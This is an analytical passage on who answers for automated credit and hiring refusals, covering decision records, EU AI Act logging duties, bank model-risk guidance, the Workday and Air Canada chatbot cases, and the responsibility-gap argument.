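Software keeps only what its designers chose to store, whereas a loan officer may remember an unusual application six months later. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), a paper by the digital rights group Masaar, points out that rejected applicants have no record of the variables used, the version applied or the reason they met the threshold for rejection. Whoever controls the records therefore determines whether an applicant who suspects a problem can make a claim that someone can examine.

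Suppose that in March the lender refused the invented applicant with a low income and some missed payments, who scored 550 when the cut-off was 580. In September she discovers that the missed payments belong to someone with the same name. With a correct file she would have scored 600 in March and received the loan. But the lender has since retrained its model and raised the cut-off to 610, and the new model gives her corrected file 590 points. If the lender has kept only her application and the current software, it will rerun the case and wrongly conclude that the mistake made no difference.

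| Record from March | What someone can find out with it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Whether the software used the other person's missed payments, and who supplied them | The credit agency corrects its file, and no trace of the error remains |
| Model and rule version | What the March model would have done with correct data | The lender can test only the new model |
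| Score | Whether a rerun reproduces the original 550 | Nobody can tell if the stored inputs and version are the right ones |
| Threshold | Whether 600 points would have been enough | The lender applies the later cut-off of 610 |
| Output, time and any human step | Whether software refused her by itself | She can't tell which rights she has |
| Notice sent | Whether the letter gave the real reason | Nobody can compare the letter with the decision |
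| Later corrections | Whether the lender repaired the file and decided again | The same error may return with her next application |

The lender should also calculate the reasons at the time of the decision and store them, because it may be unable to run the old model later. This risk is greater with a vendor's language model, which the vendor can withdraw or replace. For such a model, the record needs to include the full instructions and text the model received, its settings and its answer. Even with this record, the lender can only estimate how often the model would have refused the applicant, because its answers vary between runs.

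If several agents share the work, an error can arise when one passes information to another. An agent might omit the date of a missed payment when summarising a credit file for a second agent, which then makes the decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", a chain of records from the source data to the effects of the decision, with an entry for every handoff. An investigator could then see what the second agent received.

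Such records contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR forbids firms from keeping it longer than they need it. This is a reason to restrict access to the records and set a deletion date after the period for complaints, but not a reason to avoid keeping records at all.

### Logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article lists specific contents, such as the input data, only for certain biometric systems, so a credit or hiring system could conceivably have compliant logs that don't contain the threshold that applied on the day of a refusal. AgenticRail's blog post *EU AI Act August 2026* gives a stricter reading, in which the logs must make the sequence of events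 reconstructable.

Vendors must build in logging, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers that are financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that these duties, like the others for Annex III systems, apply from 2 December 2027. Grepture, a software vendor, has an interest in advising firms to start earlier, but the advice is correct because firms cannot recreate logs they never kept.

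Six months is short for a dispute. The applicant refused in March might discover the mistake only shortly before her log is deleted, and CK, the Austrian phone customer, was still waiting for her explanation after more than five years. US lenders have a longer and more specific duty to keep records. Regulation B requires them to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the notice they sent for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, whether a person or a program made the decision.

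### Model-risk rules for banks

Banks also have to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The main US text on this is now the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal bank regulators issued on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

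The new guidance describes how a bank would manage a scoring model from design to retirement. Developers state the model's purpose and test it. The bank then validates it, normally before first use, and compares its predictions with what borrowers go on to do. Staff keep an inventory of models and document their design, and the bank names the people responsible at each stage. Independent experts provide "effective challenge", meaning they criticise the model and have enough influence to get it changed. A good human reviewer does the same for a decision, but these experts review only the model, not individual applicants.

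This guidance is advisory, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, as well as generative and agentic AI. It therefore covers a bank's scorecard, but not a rule that rejects everyone under 18 or a language model that reads the application.

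Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, stresses that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these newer tools. The regulators plan to ask for comments on the tools but had not done so by July, according to the consultancy CRA (2026). In the UK, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, introduced principles in 2023 that apply to any technology. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA planned to refine these principles in 2026.

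A more basic limitation is that the US guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A default may cost a bank thousands, while wrongly refusing a good borrower costs it only the profit on one loan, so a bank could follow the guidance carefully and still tolerate many wrong refusals. The bank's model inventory and test results would still help the applicant, because they would show which model was in use in March and who had approved it.

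### When the vendor's software rejects candidates

Under the US guidance, a bank should validate and monitor a model it has bought, even if it does not receive the model's code, data or method. In hiring, a court is considering whether the vendor must also answer for the results.

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications. He claims that Workday discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions.

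In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 Workday again failed to have claims dismissed (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), this time involving disability and California employment law (Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it might instead expose the company to the laws of every other state and country.

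These rulings show why it can make sense to hold a vendor responsible as well as its customers, though none establishes that the software discriminated. Each employer would have seen a candidate rejected once, while the vendor could have seen the same person rejected more than 100 times. The agency theory's weakness is that it relies on the software having taken over part of the employer's role. If recruiters read the applications and made their own choices, Workday's defence would be much stronger, so the case may depend on records of what the recruiters and the software each did.

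### A firm and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could claim the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. In fact, the airline did not grant the discount after travel, and it refused his claim. It argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website.

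The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it was about wrong information, not an automated refusal. But its reasoning applies well to refusal letters. If a lender's language model tells an applicant to pay off a debt and reapply, when she would still be refused on another ground, the lender has given her wrong advice, and she may spend money following it. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the conversation. Without it, he would have depended on the airline's records.

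### Named managers

Firms that deploy AI often spread responsibility for it widely. The Bank of England found that in 2024, 84% of UK financial firms that used AI had someone accountable for their overall approach to it. For individual uses and their outputs, 72% held executives accountable, 64% developers and data scientists, and 57% the business staff who used the system. Most firms named at least three people or bodies. That can be sensible if one answers for the data, another for the model and a third for the cut-off, but if all three answer for everything, each can refer a complaint to the others.

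UK financial regulation is meant to prevent this by requiring firms to assign areas of responsibility to named senior managers. The FCA can act against a manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, after firms had struggled to apply the existing rules to new uses, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). It has no plans for rules specific to AI. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

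According to DIGIT, 94% of firms in the 2026 survey had general AI policies or principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A manager who has signed a policy but receives no error rates or complaint figures can't show that she took reasonable steps or explain much to an applicant.

### Whether anybody decided

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do, so it may be unfair to blame either its maker or its operator for the result. For a credit refusal, the argument would be that no one is responsible because no one judged the applicant or wrote the rule that excluded her.

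The obvious reply is that people chose the model, the threshold and the review policy, and can explain those choices. The threshold shows this most clearly. A lender expects to profit from an applicant if

chance of repayment × profit on a repaid loan > chance of default × loss on a default

or, rearranged,

odds of repayment > loss on a default ÷ profit on a repaid loan

If a default costs the invented lender 4,000 euros and a repaid loan earns it 250, it should lend only when the odds of repayment are above 16 to 1, which is the cut-off of 580 on its scale. If it earned 500 euros on each repaid loan, the required odds would fall to 8 to 1 and the cut-off to 560. An applicant with 570 points has about a 92% chance of repaying. The model supplied that estimate, but a manager decided that 92% was too low at the lender's current prices. She can give the applicant that reason, and a regulator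 can ask whether the reason is sound.

Masaar likewise looks for responsibility in a firm's choices of purpose, data and thresholds. One of its examples is iTutorGroup, which paid 365,000 dollars in 2023 to settle a US discrimination suit. The US employment regulator alleged that the company's software had automatically rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because they were women aged 55 or older or men aged 60 or older. If that is true, somebody had to set those age limits, even though no recruiter had to reject the applicants.

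The reply is weaker when nobody chose the feature that caused the harm. No one at the lender decided to mix up two people with the same name, and no one told the language models in Roy and colleagues' tests to mark down a résumé because of its surname. But someone did decide whether to let applicants check their data before a refusal and how thoroughly to test the model. Those choices can also be explained, though the explanation may justify them. A manager who tested the system carefully and acted on the results may not deserve blame for a rare error.

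The firm should pay to put errors right even when no individual was at fault, because it chose to save the cost of a reviewer on every application and is the only party that can correct the applicant's file. Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, but an applicant with someone else's missed payments on her record mainly needs a person who can look up the March decision and has the authority to change it.
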